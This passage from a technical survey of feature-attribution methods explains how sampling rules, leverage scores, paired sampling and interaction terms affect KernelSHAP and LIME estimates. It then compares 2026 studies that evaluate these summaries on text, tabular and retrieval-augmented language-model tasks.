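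The error can still be very large. With 20 features, 1,000 subsets drawn with equal probability have only about a 4% chance of including any subset with exactly one feature intact or exactly one hidden. If such a subset is drawn, its enormous weight dominates the fit.

Without this correction, the sampling rule changes which values the regression estimates. If KernelSHAP drew all subset sizes equally often without reweighting, its effective kernel would be 1/C(d, s) instead of the Shapley kernel. In the earlier four-feature example, where Shapley and Banzhaf values order the features differently, feature 1's Shapley value is 0.033 higher than feature 2's. The modified regression would converge to a gap of 0.010, so using more subsets would not remove the error.

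### What LIME samples

LIME weights its samples by their distance from the input but does not correct for how it drew them. Its effective kernel is therefore the sampling probability times the kernel weight, and the software samples differently for each type of data.

For images, the software keeps each superpixel with probability 1/2 and hides it otherwise. All subsets are equally likely, so the effective kernel is the default kernel, exp(−8D²). Our earlier findings about LIME for images therefore still hold.

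For text, the software first draws the number of words to delete, with every number from 1 to d equally likely, and then chooses which words to delete. A subset with s words intact has a probability of 1/(d C(d, s)), which makes the effective kernel proportional to

exp(−8D²)/C(d, s)

The exception is the full text, which enters the sample exactly once. Mardaoui and Garreau derive their formula for the scores in the limit of many samples, so it already includes the effect of this rule.

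Lin and colleagues counted every subset once when they calculated that text LIME was almost identical to the Banzhaf value. The sampling rule would give a different result, even with their nearly flat kernel. In the gap formula, C(d − 2, s − 1) comparisons between two features involve subsets of size s. The sampling rule multiplies each comparison by 1/C(d, s), so their total weight is proportional to s(d − s). A Beta Shapley value weights them in the same way if the probability of keeping a feature follows a Beta(2, 2) distribution. For long texts, text LIME therefore uses a much wider range of subset sizes than the Banzhaf value.

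For tabular data, the software samples a bin for each feature in proportion to the bin's frequency in the training data. Numerical features have quartile bins, so each keeps its original bin about a quarter of the time. With ten features and the default kernel, this gives a weighted Banzhaf value that keeps each feature with probability t = 0.27, instead of the 0.52 we found by counting every subset once. A categorical feature keeps its original category with probability equal to that category's frequency, so a common category is kept more often than a rare one. The summary therefore treats features differently regardless of the predictions.

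The next table shows which subsets determine the gap between two scores, for 20 features (all numerical in the case of tables).

| Method | 1 to 6 intact | 7 to 13 intact | 14 to 19 intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 32% | 37% | 32% |
| Banzhaf value | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| LIME, images | 2% | 90% | 8% |
| LIME, text | 5% | 51% | 44% |
| LIME, tables | 69% | 31% | under 0.01% |

Only LIME for images is close to the Banzhaf value. LIME for text relies much more on nearly complete texts. LIME for tables relies mostly on inputs with at least 14 of the 20 features changed, although the kernel was meant to keep the explanation local.

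The flu scores, without a ridge penalty, change as follows:

| Data | Every subset once | With LIME's sampling rule |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.562, 0.462, 0.058 | 0.562, 0.462, 0.058 |
| Text | 0.562, 0.462, 0.058 | 0.435, 0.335, −0.069 |
| Tables | 0.462, 0.362, 0.033 | 0.333, 0.233, 0.010 |

In the text version, headache gets a negative score although it never lowers the prediction. It raises the prediction only when all three features are present, and that subset appears once in 5,000 samples. Among the pairs, the one without headache has by far the highest prediction, so the regression gives headache a negative coefficient. This error shrinks quickly as texts get longer. With 20 words, a word outside an interacting pair gets a score of only about −0.001 times the pair's term.

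### Small weights and the ridge penalty

LIME scores also have sampling noise. For images, a score's standard error is roughly 2e/√m, where m is the number of samples and e is the typical error of the additive fit. If e is 0.1, then 1,000 samples give a standard error of about 0.006. Two superpixels whose scores differ by 0.005 could easily swap ranks in the next run.

*GLIME* (2023) traces part of LIME's instability to small weights, which let the ridge penalty outweigh the data, as we saw with narrow kernels. For images, the penalty multiplies each score by approximately

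(m w̄/4) / (m w̄/4 + λ)

where w̄ is the average weight. With the default image kernel, w̄ is about 0.5, so 1,000 samples and a penalty of λ = 1 shrink the scores by less than 1%. If a narrower kernel reduced w̄ to 0.001, the scores would lose 80% of their size, and what remained would depend on the few samples that happened to fall near the input.

GLIME-Binomial draws subsets in proportion to their LIME weights and then counts every sample equally. The effective kernel stays the same, so without a penalty it and LIME have the same target. But the squared errors are no longer tiny, and GLIME-Binomial needs far fewer samples for stable scores. Other GLIME variants add Laplace or uniform noise to the feature values to keep samples closer to the input, which changes the predictions as well as the sampling.

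### Which subset sizes to sample

Drawing subsets in proportion to the Shapley kernel is convenient, but it isn't necessarily the most accurate rule. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, a 2024 paper by Musco and Witter, proposes using leverage scores instead. A subset's leverage score measures how strongly the full regression depends on that subset's prediction. For KernelSHAP it is

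1/C(d, |S|)

so all sizes from 1 to d − 1 are equally likely.

The Shapley kernel gives subsets with one intact feature a very large weight, but the efficiency constraint already fixes part of the information they could add to the regression. After removing that part, the regression row for a subset with s of the d features intact has squared length s(d − s)/d, which is smallest when s is 1 or d − 1. Multiplying this by the kernel cancels its factor of 1/(s(d − s)) and leaves 1/C(d, s), up to a constant.

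With 20 features, the sampling rules compare as follows:

| Sampling rule | One feature intact or one hidden | 7 to 13 intact |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the Shapley kernel | 30% | 21% |
| Leverage scores | 11% | 37% |
| All subsets equally likely | 0.004% | 88% |

With 20 features, only 40 subsets have exactly one feature intact or exactly one hidden. If we draw 1,000 subsets in proportion to the Shapley kernel, about 300 fall on these 40, so most of those 300 are repeats. Software can avoid the repeats by sampling without replacement and by evaluating all subsets of a given size when there are few of them.

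Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, state the guarantee for leverage scores. The required number of samples grows like

d log(d/δ) + d/(εδ)

With probability 1 − δ, the estimated scores then fit the predictions on all subsets almost as well as the exact Shapley values do, with a weighted squared error at most 1 + ε times as large. Call the smallest possible error L. The extra error equals (d − 1)‖φ̂ − φ‖² if we scale the kernel as they do, so the guarantee implies

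‖φ̂ − φ‖² ≤ εL/(d − 1)

The bound depends on how far the model is from additive. For an additive model, L is zero and the estimate is exact. The formula for the number of samples leaves out constant factors, so it doesn't give the exact number needed in a particular case.

### Sampling subsets in pairs

Covert and Lee also proposed evaluating each sampled subset together with its complement. In the table that opens this section, the attribution to headache was 0.5 when estimated from the subsets {1} and {2}, and −0.5 when estimated from their complements. Estimating from all four subsets gave (0.45, 0.35, 0), close to the exact Shapley values.

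Pairing works because the regression then depends only on the differences v_S − v_{S'}, where S' is the complement of S. Suppose the model has an interaction term c for fever and cough. This term adds c to the difference if both features are in S, −c if both are in S', and nothing if one is in each. An additive model in which each feature contributes c/2 would produce the same differences. The Shapley value also gives each feature half of the interaction term, so this interaction causes no error.

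Mayer and Wüthrich prove that paired KernelSHAP is exact for any model without interactions among three or more features. It needs only d − 1 independent subsets and their complements. A single random order and its reverse also give exact values for such a model, because each feature in an interacting pair comes after the other in one of the two orders.

The following table gives large-sample approximations of the standard errors for fever's Shapley value in the flu example, based on 100 sampled predictions. Drawing 100 predictions would be pointless in practice when there are only eight, but it allows an exact comparison here.

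| Estimator | Single draws | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average (unbiased KernelSHAP) | 0.043 | 0.019 |
| Orders of arrival | 0.033 | 0.005 |
| Regression (KernelSHAP) | 0.032 | 0.003 |

Pairing helps so much here because the only interaction beyond pairs is the small term of 0.1 for all three features.

Mayer and Wüthrich also prove that pairing never increases KernelSHAP's variance in large samples, but they compare n pairs with n single subsets, so the paired version runs the model twice as often. When both versions run the model equally often, pairing can make the estimate worse. This happens with the alarm from the section on interactions, which sounds when at least two of three sensors detect smoke. The additive fit is too high for every single sensor and too low for every pair, so the errors on a subset and its complement have opposite signs and reinforce each other. With 100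 predictions, pairing raises the standard error from 0.047 to 0.067.

*Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) shows that pairing reduces the weighted-average estimator's error exactly when the average product of v_S and v_{S'} is positive. Probabilities are never negative, so pairing practically always helps this estimator explain them. Log-odds can have opposite signs on a subset and its complement, in which case pairing may not help.

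Whether to use pairs of orders or pairs of subsets for the regression depends on the model. In an example with ten features, Mayer and Wüthrich found that a pair of orders gave more precise scores than a pair of subsets. But a pair of orders takes about 20 predictions while a pair of subsets takes two, and the regression was more precise per prediction.

Another advantage of orders is that even a single one gives each group of features the correct total when the groups don't interact with one another. Mayer and Wüthrich tested this on a model with five features, in which features 1 and 2 interacted only with each other. One order and its reverse gave features 1 and 2 their exact Shapley values, although feature 4 received 1.48 instead of 0.60. The paired regression did not recover the values for features 1 and 2 exactly, even with 100 sampled pairs.

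### Adding interactions to the regression

If interactions cause the error, the regression can include them. PolySHAP fits the sampled predictions with a score for each feature and extra coefficients for chosen groups. It then divides each group's coefficient equally among its members:

φ_i = c_i + Σ_{T containing i} c_T/|T|

Here c_i and c_T are the coefficients of feature i and group T. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that this gives the exact Shapley values once the sample includes every subset, whichever groups the regression contains. A more accurate polynomial leaves less of v to cause sampling noise.

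Fumagalli and colleagues also prove that, with paired samples, KernelSHAP and PolySHAP with all pairs give identical estimates, as long as there are enough samples to fit the larger regression. This extends Mayer and Wüthrich's result to models with interactions of any size. The pair coefficients are therefore unnecessary, since paired KernelSHAP gives the same estimates with a much smaller regression. Improving on it requires groups of three. In the experiments, adding groups of four to a paired regression with all groups of three did not change the estimates, but they have not proved that this always holds.

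The experiments covered 15 prediction tasks with 8 to 101 features, using 30 inputs per task and at most 20,000 predictions per input. With paired sampling, including all groups of three features in the regression gave the lowest errors on five tabular datasets with 8 to 30 features. With 60 or more features, the gains were modest because the regression could include only a few of these groups. The number of possible groups grows from 364 with 14 features to 166,650 with 101.

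The only competitor with similar accuracy was RegressionMSR, which approximates the predictions with decision trees and corrects the remaining error by sampling. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that it had an advantage on the tabular tasks, where the explained models were also made of trees. It did poorly on one synthetic task with 60 features.

### How many predictions are enough

Li and colleagues give a guarantee with explicit constants. Their estimator is a weighted average, like unbiased KernelSHAP, but it draws size s with probability proportional to 1/√(s(d − s)). This lies between the Shapley kernel's rule and the equal treatment of sizes under leverage scores. If every prediction lies between −C and C, then

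(4dDC²/ε²) log(2/δ)

predictions are enough to keep the length of the error in φ below ε with probability 1 − δ. For the Shapley value, D is 6.2 with 20 features and never exceeds π², so the required number of predictions grows in proportion to d.

For a model with 20 features that predicts probabilities between 0 and 1, the formula gives about 182,000 predictions to keep the error below 0.1 with 95% confidence. Subtracting 0.5 from every prediction halves C without changing the Shapley values, which reduces the requirement to about 46,000. The guarantee covers the worst possible model, so a typical model should need fewer.

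The algorithm Adalina extends this subtraction. While it samples, it learns a function whose Shapley values are all zero and subtracts it from the predictions. This leaves the Shapley values being estimated unchanged but shrinks the numbers that cause the noise. Li and colleagues prove that this lowers the mean squared error without weakening the guarantee, and the algorithm's memory use grows only in proportion to d.

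*First-Order Efficiency* proposes another adaptive method, EASE. It uses a first batch of predictions to fit an approximation h and to find the subsets on which h is inaccurate. It then samples those subsets more often and corrects for the uneven sampling. In numerical experiments, EASE had a lower mean squared error than existing estimators with the same number of predictions. The formula behind it becomes accurate once the number of samples exceeds d times a power of log d, which is far below 2^d.

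Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use a much smaller default of 5d sampled subsets. They estimate a feature's average marginal contribution at several probabilities of keeping the other features and combine the results by numerical integration. At each probability, they oversample subsets of rare sizes and reweight them. They chose 5d by experiment, so it has no guarantee of accuracy.

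For a particular explanation, estimating the error from the sample itself is more informative. Covert and Lee do this for KernelSHAP. Its variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/m, so an early estimate can also be used to predict how many more samples a given precision will require. Mayer and Wüthrich derive a formula for the standard errors, which was already accurate at 256 samples in a test with four features and 1,000 repeated runs. Fan and colleagues stop sampling when the largest standard error falls below a small fraction of the range of the scores, such as 2.5%.

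These standard errors measure only the uncertainty from sampling subsets. Merrick and Taly point out that the replacement values for hidden features are usually a small sample too, and that earlier methods did not report the resulting uncertainty. Under marginal removal, this uncertainty is easy to estimate because, by linearity, the Shapley values are the average of those for each replacement row. The spread across rows therefore gives a confidence interval. If fever's score has a standard deviation of 0.3 across 100 rows, its standard error is 0.03. Using more rows would reduce this error, but evaluating more subsets would not.

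## Experiments that compare summaries on real models

The cleanest way to compare two summaries is to record the prediction vector v once and multiply it by both matrices. The model, the input and the removal method are then the same, so any difference between the explanations comes from the matrix A. If there are too many subsets for that, both methods should at least hide features in the same way and run the model equally often. Each method should also be run several times, because two estimates of the same summary also differ.

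Four studies from 2026 show how rarely experiments meet these conditions. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) compared leave-one-out, LIME and KernelSHAP on the words of short texts. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti et al., 2026) compared LIME with several versions of KernelSHAP on documents given to a language model. The other two studies used tabular data. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino et al., 2026) covered 32 datasets, and *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) studied one dataset closely.

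| Study | How the methods hide features | Model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Delaunay | All delete words | Number of words + 1 for leave-one-out, up to 512 for KernelSHAP |
| Randl and colleagues | All leave out documents | Up to 10 per document for KernelSHAP |
| Pereira and colleagues | LIME adds random noise, the others use a baseline | Number of features + 1 for leave-one-out, 200 for LIME and KernelSHAP |
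| Patel | LIME draws random values, KernelSHAP takes values from real rows | 5,000 for LIME, 60,000 for KernelSHAP |

Only the studies of words and documents keep the removal method fixed. No study runs the model the same number of times for leave-one-out as for the sampled methods.

### Words in short texts

Delaunay tested decision models, which are language models that return a probability for each answer on a fixed list instead of writing text. The main comparison used 100 inputs and a model with 0.8 billion parameters. The model's two tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI) and rating the urgency of invented emergency-room notes.

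The table gives three measures for the questions with three possible answers. The drop is the average fall in the answer's probability after deleting between 1% and 50% of the words, starting with the highest-scoring words. The deletion score is the average probability while deleting all the words one by one, so lower is better. The insertion score is the average probability while adding words to an empty text, so higher is better.

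| Task and measure | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, drop | 0.591 | 0.663 | 0.658 | 0.195 |
| e-SNLI, deletion | 0.320 | 0.238 | 0.197 | 0.510 |
| e-SNLI, insertion | 0.790 | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.493 |
| Emergency notes, drop | 0.433 | 0.464 | 0.453 | 0.056 |
| Emergency notes, deletion | 0.197 | 0.152 | 0.122 | 0.561 |
| Emergency notes, insertion | 0.808 | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.502 |

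All three methods did far better than a random order. KernelSHAP had the best deletion scores, but leave-one-out, which runs the model only once per word, had the best insertion score on e-SNLI. A difference as small as 0.663 against 0.658 means little because the sampled rankings had not converged. On ten inputs, rankings from 512 subsets had a rank correlation of only 0.78 to 0.84 with rankings from 1,024 subsets.

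The methods came out in a different order when they were compared on how well they picked out words that ought to matter. The emergency notes contained sentences with clinical signs, such as very low blood pressure. Of the top-ranked words, 55% came from these sentences under leave-one-out, 50% under LIME and 48% under KernelSHAP.

The most informative test used 86 further cases with a known answer. In each, the question included a rule to treat a routine note as an emergency if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". The table shows how many of the code words each method ranked at the top when the model followed the rule.

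| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Both of two needed | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Either of two enough | 71% | 89% | 100% |
| Any of three enough | 64% | 57% | 100% |

The matrices explain most of this pattern. If any one of three code words is enough on its own, each changes the prediction only when the other two are absent. Each word therefore has a leave-one-out score of 0, a Shapley value of 1/3 and a Banzhaf value of 1/4. With LIME's default text settings and 20 words, a code word scores only about 0.15 higher than an irrelevant word, so sampling noise can more easily hide the difference. Leave-one-out still found many code words, presumably because deleting one lowered the probability very slightly.

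The exact percentages are less certain than the pattern. The last row is based on 28 evaluations, and a random ranking found 40% of the code words in them, which suggests that few of the evaluations are independent.

Because probabilities near 1 hardly change, Delaunay also ran KernelSHAP on log-odds, which changes v but not A. Across four models, the log-odds version did significantly better than ordinary KernelSHAP when the drop was measured in log-odds, but the two did not differ significantly when it was measured in probability. The scale mattered more for interactions between pairs. When any one of three code words was enough, Shapley interaction scores identified the rule in 89% of cases on log-odds and 57% on probabilities. When two words were both necessary, they identified it in 92% of cases on log-odds and 100% on probabilities.

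### Tables of data

Patel tested how replacing exact ages with the midpoints of age groups affects an explanation. A random forest used 12 features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Patel kept the forest unchanged, grouped the ages in six ways and explained the predictions for the same 120 people each time, with three runs of KernelSHAP and five of LIME.

With KernelSHAP, each of the six groupings changed the score for age 2.4 to 59 times as much as rerunning the method on the original data did. With LIME, only two of the six changed it more than a rerun did. As a share of all attributions, KernelSHAP's changes were 3 to 14 times as large as LIME's, while LIME's scores varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as KernelSHAP's did. The ranking of the features barely changed under either method.

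LIME may look more robust here, but Patel offers three other explanations that the experiment cannot separate:

- Shapley values must add up to the change in the prediction, so they have to move when the prediction moves. LIME's scores are slopes, and its constant can absorb the shift.
- KernelSHAP in effect explains a person with a grouped age against data with grouped ages. LIME fits a straight line through the ungrouped ages, which smooths out the steps between groups.
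- LIME's random variation may hide an effect of similar size.

Efficiency alone is probably not the reason, because in an additive model leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value give age the same score as the Shapley value, so grouping would change all three equally. LIME's slope matters more. Patel switched off LIME's default binning, which would have grouped the ages, so the regression used actual ages instead of zeros and ones for hidden and intact features. If the prediction rises steadily with age, moving a person from 44 to 52 changes the Shapley value but leaves the slope unchanged. In this form LIME does not summarise v, so the experiment gives little evidence about the choice of A.

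With 12 features, Patel could have run the model on all 4,096 subsets, which would have taken 2.7 times as many runs as KernelSHAP's 1,500. Patel could then have applied every matrix to the same predictions, without noise from sampling subsets.

Patel's comparison with repeated runs is still worth copying, and Decker and colleagues' sensitivity table lacks one. In Patel's comparison, the grouped and original explanations shared their random draws, but the repeated runs did not. A change smaller than the variation between runs can therefore be real, though a user who compares two separate LIME runs could not detect it.

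Pereira and colleagues trained three models on each of their 32 datasets and measured how much explanations changed after small changes to the input. For correctly classified examples, the average change was between 0.12 and 0.45 for LIME and between 0.99 and 1.40 for KernelSHAP, depending on the accuracy of the models. The settings may account for much of the gap. The datasets had 93 features on average, and one had 1,776. KernelSHAP used only 200 subsets, too few to determine its scores on the widest datasets. LIME used a very narrow kernel, so the ridge penalty may have outweighed the data.

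### Prompts and retrieved documents

Each extra subset takes more compute when the model is a large language model, so researchers have looked for summaries that need few runs. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) leaves out random parts of the context and measures how likely the model still is to produce its original response. According to *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), it then fits a lasso to the log-odds. A lasso is not a linear summary, but it can work with fewer runs than there are parts, because a response usually depends on only a few of them. Leave-one-out needs one run for each part.

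Randl and colleagues studied systems in which a language model answers from documents found by a search. On 200 questions with five passages each, LIME and the versions of KernelSHAP were about equally good at identifying the passages whose removal changed the answer. ContextCite did much worse, but they explain this by the fact that it gave one score for the whole response, while the other methods scored each output token. The gap is therefore not evidence against the lasso.

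The summaries may have tied partly because the language models relied on a few documents and nearly ignored the rest. If a single passage contains the answer, any reasonable summary will rank it first.

To get more from a limited number of model runs, Randl and colleagues repeatedly draw small groups from the subsets they have already evaluated, apply KernelSHAP to each group and average the results. With five documents and 20 evaluated subsets, this came closer to the exact Shapley values than ordinary KernelSHAP did. But five documents have only 32 subsets, so computing the exact values would have taken just 12 more runs. The method avoids many more runs in their main experiments, which used 100 runs instead of 1,024 for ten documents, but they tested its accuracy only with five documents.

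Leave-one-out can also become cheaper for someone with access to the model's internals. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, replace deletion with a dial that gradually withdraws attention from one part of the prompt. They write the output as a Taylor series in these dials and compute its derivatives while turning all the dials at once by random amounts. Averaging over several random draws separates the effects of the individual parts. For an error of ε, the number of evaluations grows like

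√log(1/ε)/ε

and does not depend on the length of the prompt, provided that the higher terms of the series shrink fast enough. The evidence from real models is still thin. Their test used 12 passages and a model with one billion parameters, and they call the experiments "extremely minimal". They also say that 12 ordinary runs may be faster at this size.

*Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) presents a method for discarding unneeded context and compares leave-one-out scores with Shapley values for this task. It reports that leave-one-out is a reasonable choice when computation is scarce, but that Shapley values are better when accuracy matters more.

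Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) did evaluate every subset. In *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, they asked two language models to complete "3+2=" after 8,192 different prompts. Each prompt had one of seven instructions or none, and any combination of ten worked examples, five of which were wrong. Regressions with one coefficient for each part of the prompt explained 72% of the variation in performance for Mistral-7B and 77% for GPT-OSS-20B. Separate scores for the parts therefore leave about a quarter of the variation unexplained, even on a sum this simple. Predictions like these would be ideal for comparing matrices, because there would be no noise from sampling subsets.

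### Tests that favour one summary

Better data would not settle which summary is best if the test favours one of them. Each summary implies an additive model of the predictions. The leave-one-out model starts from the full prediction and subtracts the scores of the hidden features. The Shapley model starts from the prediction with everything hidden and adds the scores of the intact features. The Banzhaf model also adds the scores of the intact features, but starts from the constant of its regression. The table gives the root-mean-square error of these models in the flu example, for three choices of test subsets.

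| Subsets in the test | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0.281 | 0.179 | 0.115 |
| Everything intact, or one feature hidden | 0 | 0.191 | 0.122 |
| Everything intact, or everything hidden | 0.424 | 0 | 0.138 |

Each summary wins one test, and its definition guarantees the win.

The same thing happens in published benchmarks. Pereira and colleagues used Faithfulness Estimate, which hides features one at a time and correlates the drops in the prediction with the attribution scores. If leave-one-out uses the same replacement values as the test, its correlation is 1 by construction. For correctly classified examples, the average correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.94 for leave-one-out, 0.28 to 0.57 for KernelSHAP, and −0.08 to 0.28 for LIME. Pereira and colleagues suggest that leave-one-out scores so highly because it works like the test. When they hid features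 cumulatively in order of importance, the three methods' averages differed by at most about 0.04.

*SPEX* (2025), which introduces a method for finding interactions in long inputs, reports the opposite bias. Among methods that give each feature one score, LIME and the Banzhaf value were the most faithful, and Shapley values became less faithful as inputs grew longer. A test of how well the scores predict the output on random subsets would produce this result, because the regression behind the Banzhaf value minimises the error in those predictions.

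*TokenShapley* (2025) makes a similar complaint about ContextCite. It attributes ContextCite's strong result on news articles to the method directly optimising the evaluation measure, a drop in log-probability. This is slightly overstated, because ContextCite fits log-odds on random subsets, while the measure is computed by removing the top-ranked sources from the full context. But the two are similar enough to give ContextCite an advantage.

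Deleting words in order of rank, as Delaunay did, is more neutral, but the first deletion still favours leave-one-out, which by definition ranks the word with the largest individual effect first. Planted code words partly avoid this problem because the experimenter sets the right answer independently of v. The experimenter still chooses the rules, though, and a benchmark made only of rules that need every code word would have shown no weakness in leave-one-out.

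### Choosing by question or by score

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna and colleagues, first appeared in 2022) found that methods disagree often enough for the choice to matter. Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation between its explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 across six methods and four tasks. Patel adds that practitioners settled such conflicts with ad hoc rules of thumb. Some of the six methods use gradients, so the figure reflects more than the choice of A.

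Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two explanations is correct, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. On this view, the user's question should determine the summary. Someone who wants to know whether an answer would survive without a certain document needs leave-one-out. A bank that has to explain a credit score needs efficiency. A security team looking for every word that could set off an alarm needs a summary that also covers small subsets. But many users only want to know what mattered, and several summaries answer that question.

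*WeightedSHAP*, by Kwon and Zou, computes several semivalues for a prediction and keeps the one that does best on a measure the user chooses. Kwon and Zou argue that the Shapley value can rank a less influential feature above a more influential one because it weights all subset sizes equally. For their main measure, they start with every feature hidden, restore the features in order of importance, and add up the prediction's distances from the full prediction along the way.

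In the flu example, this measure gives every semivalue the same score. They all rank fever first, then cough, then headache, so the predictions rise to 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9 and the distances add up to 0.7. Because the measure depends only on the ranking, it can't determine whether fever should get an attribution of 0.2 or 0.7.

Choosing a semivalue separately for each prediction also makes the matrix A depend on v, so the summary is no longer linear. Two patients may then get scores from different matrices, and a higher fever score for one patient may reflect the matrix rather than the model.

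Choosing a method by its score works better when the score measures the user's actual goal. A company that shortens prompts to save money can measure how many questions its model still answers correctly after each method removes half of the context. It can choose one matrix for all prompts, which keeps the summary linear, and check the choice on new questions.
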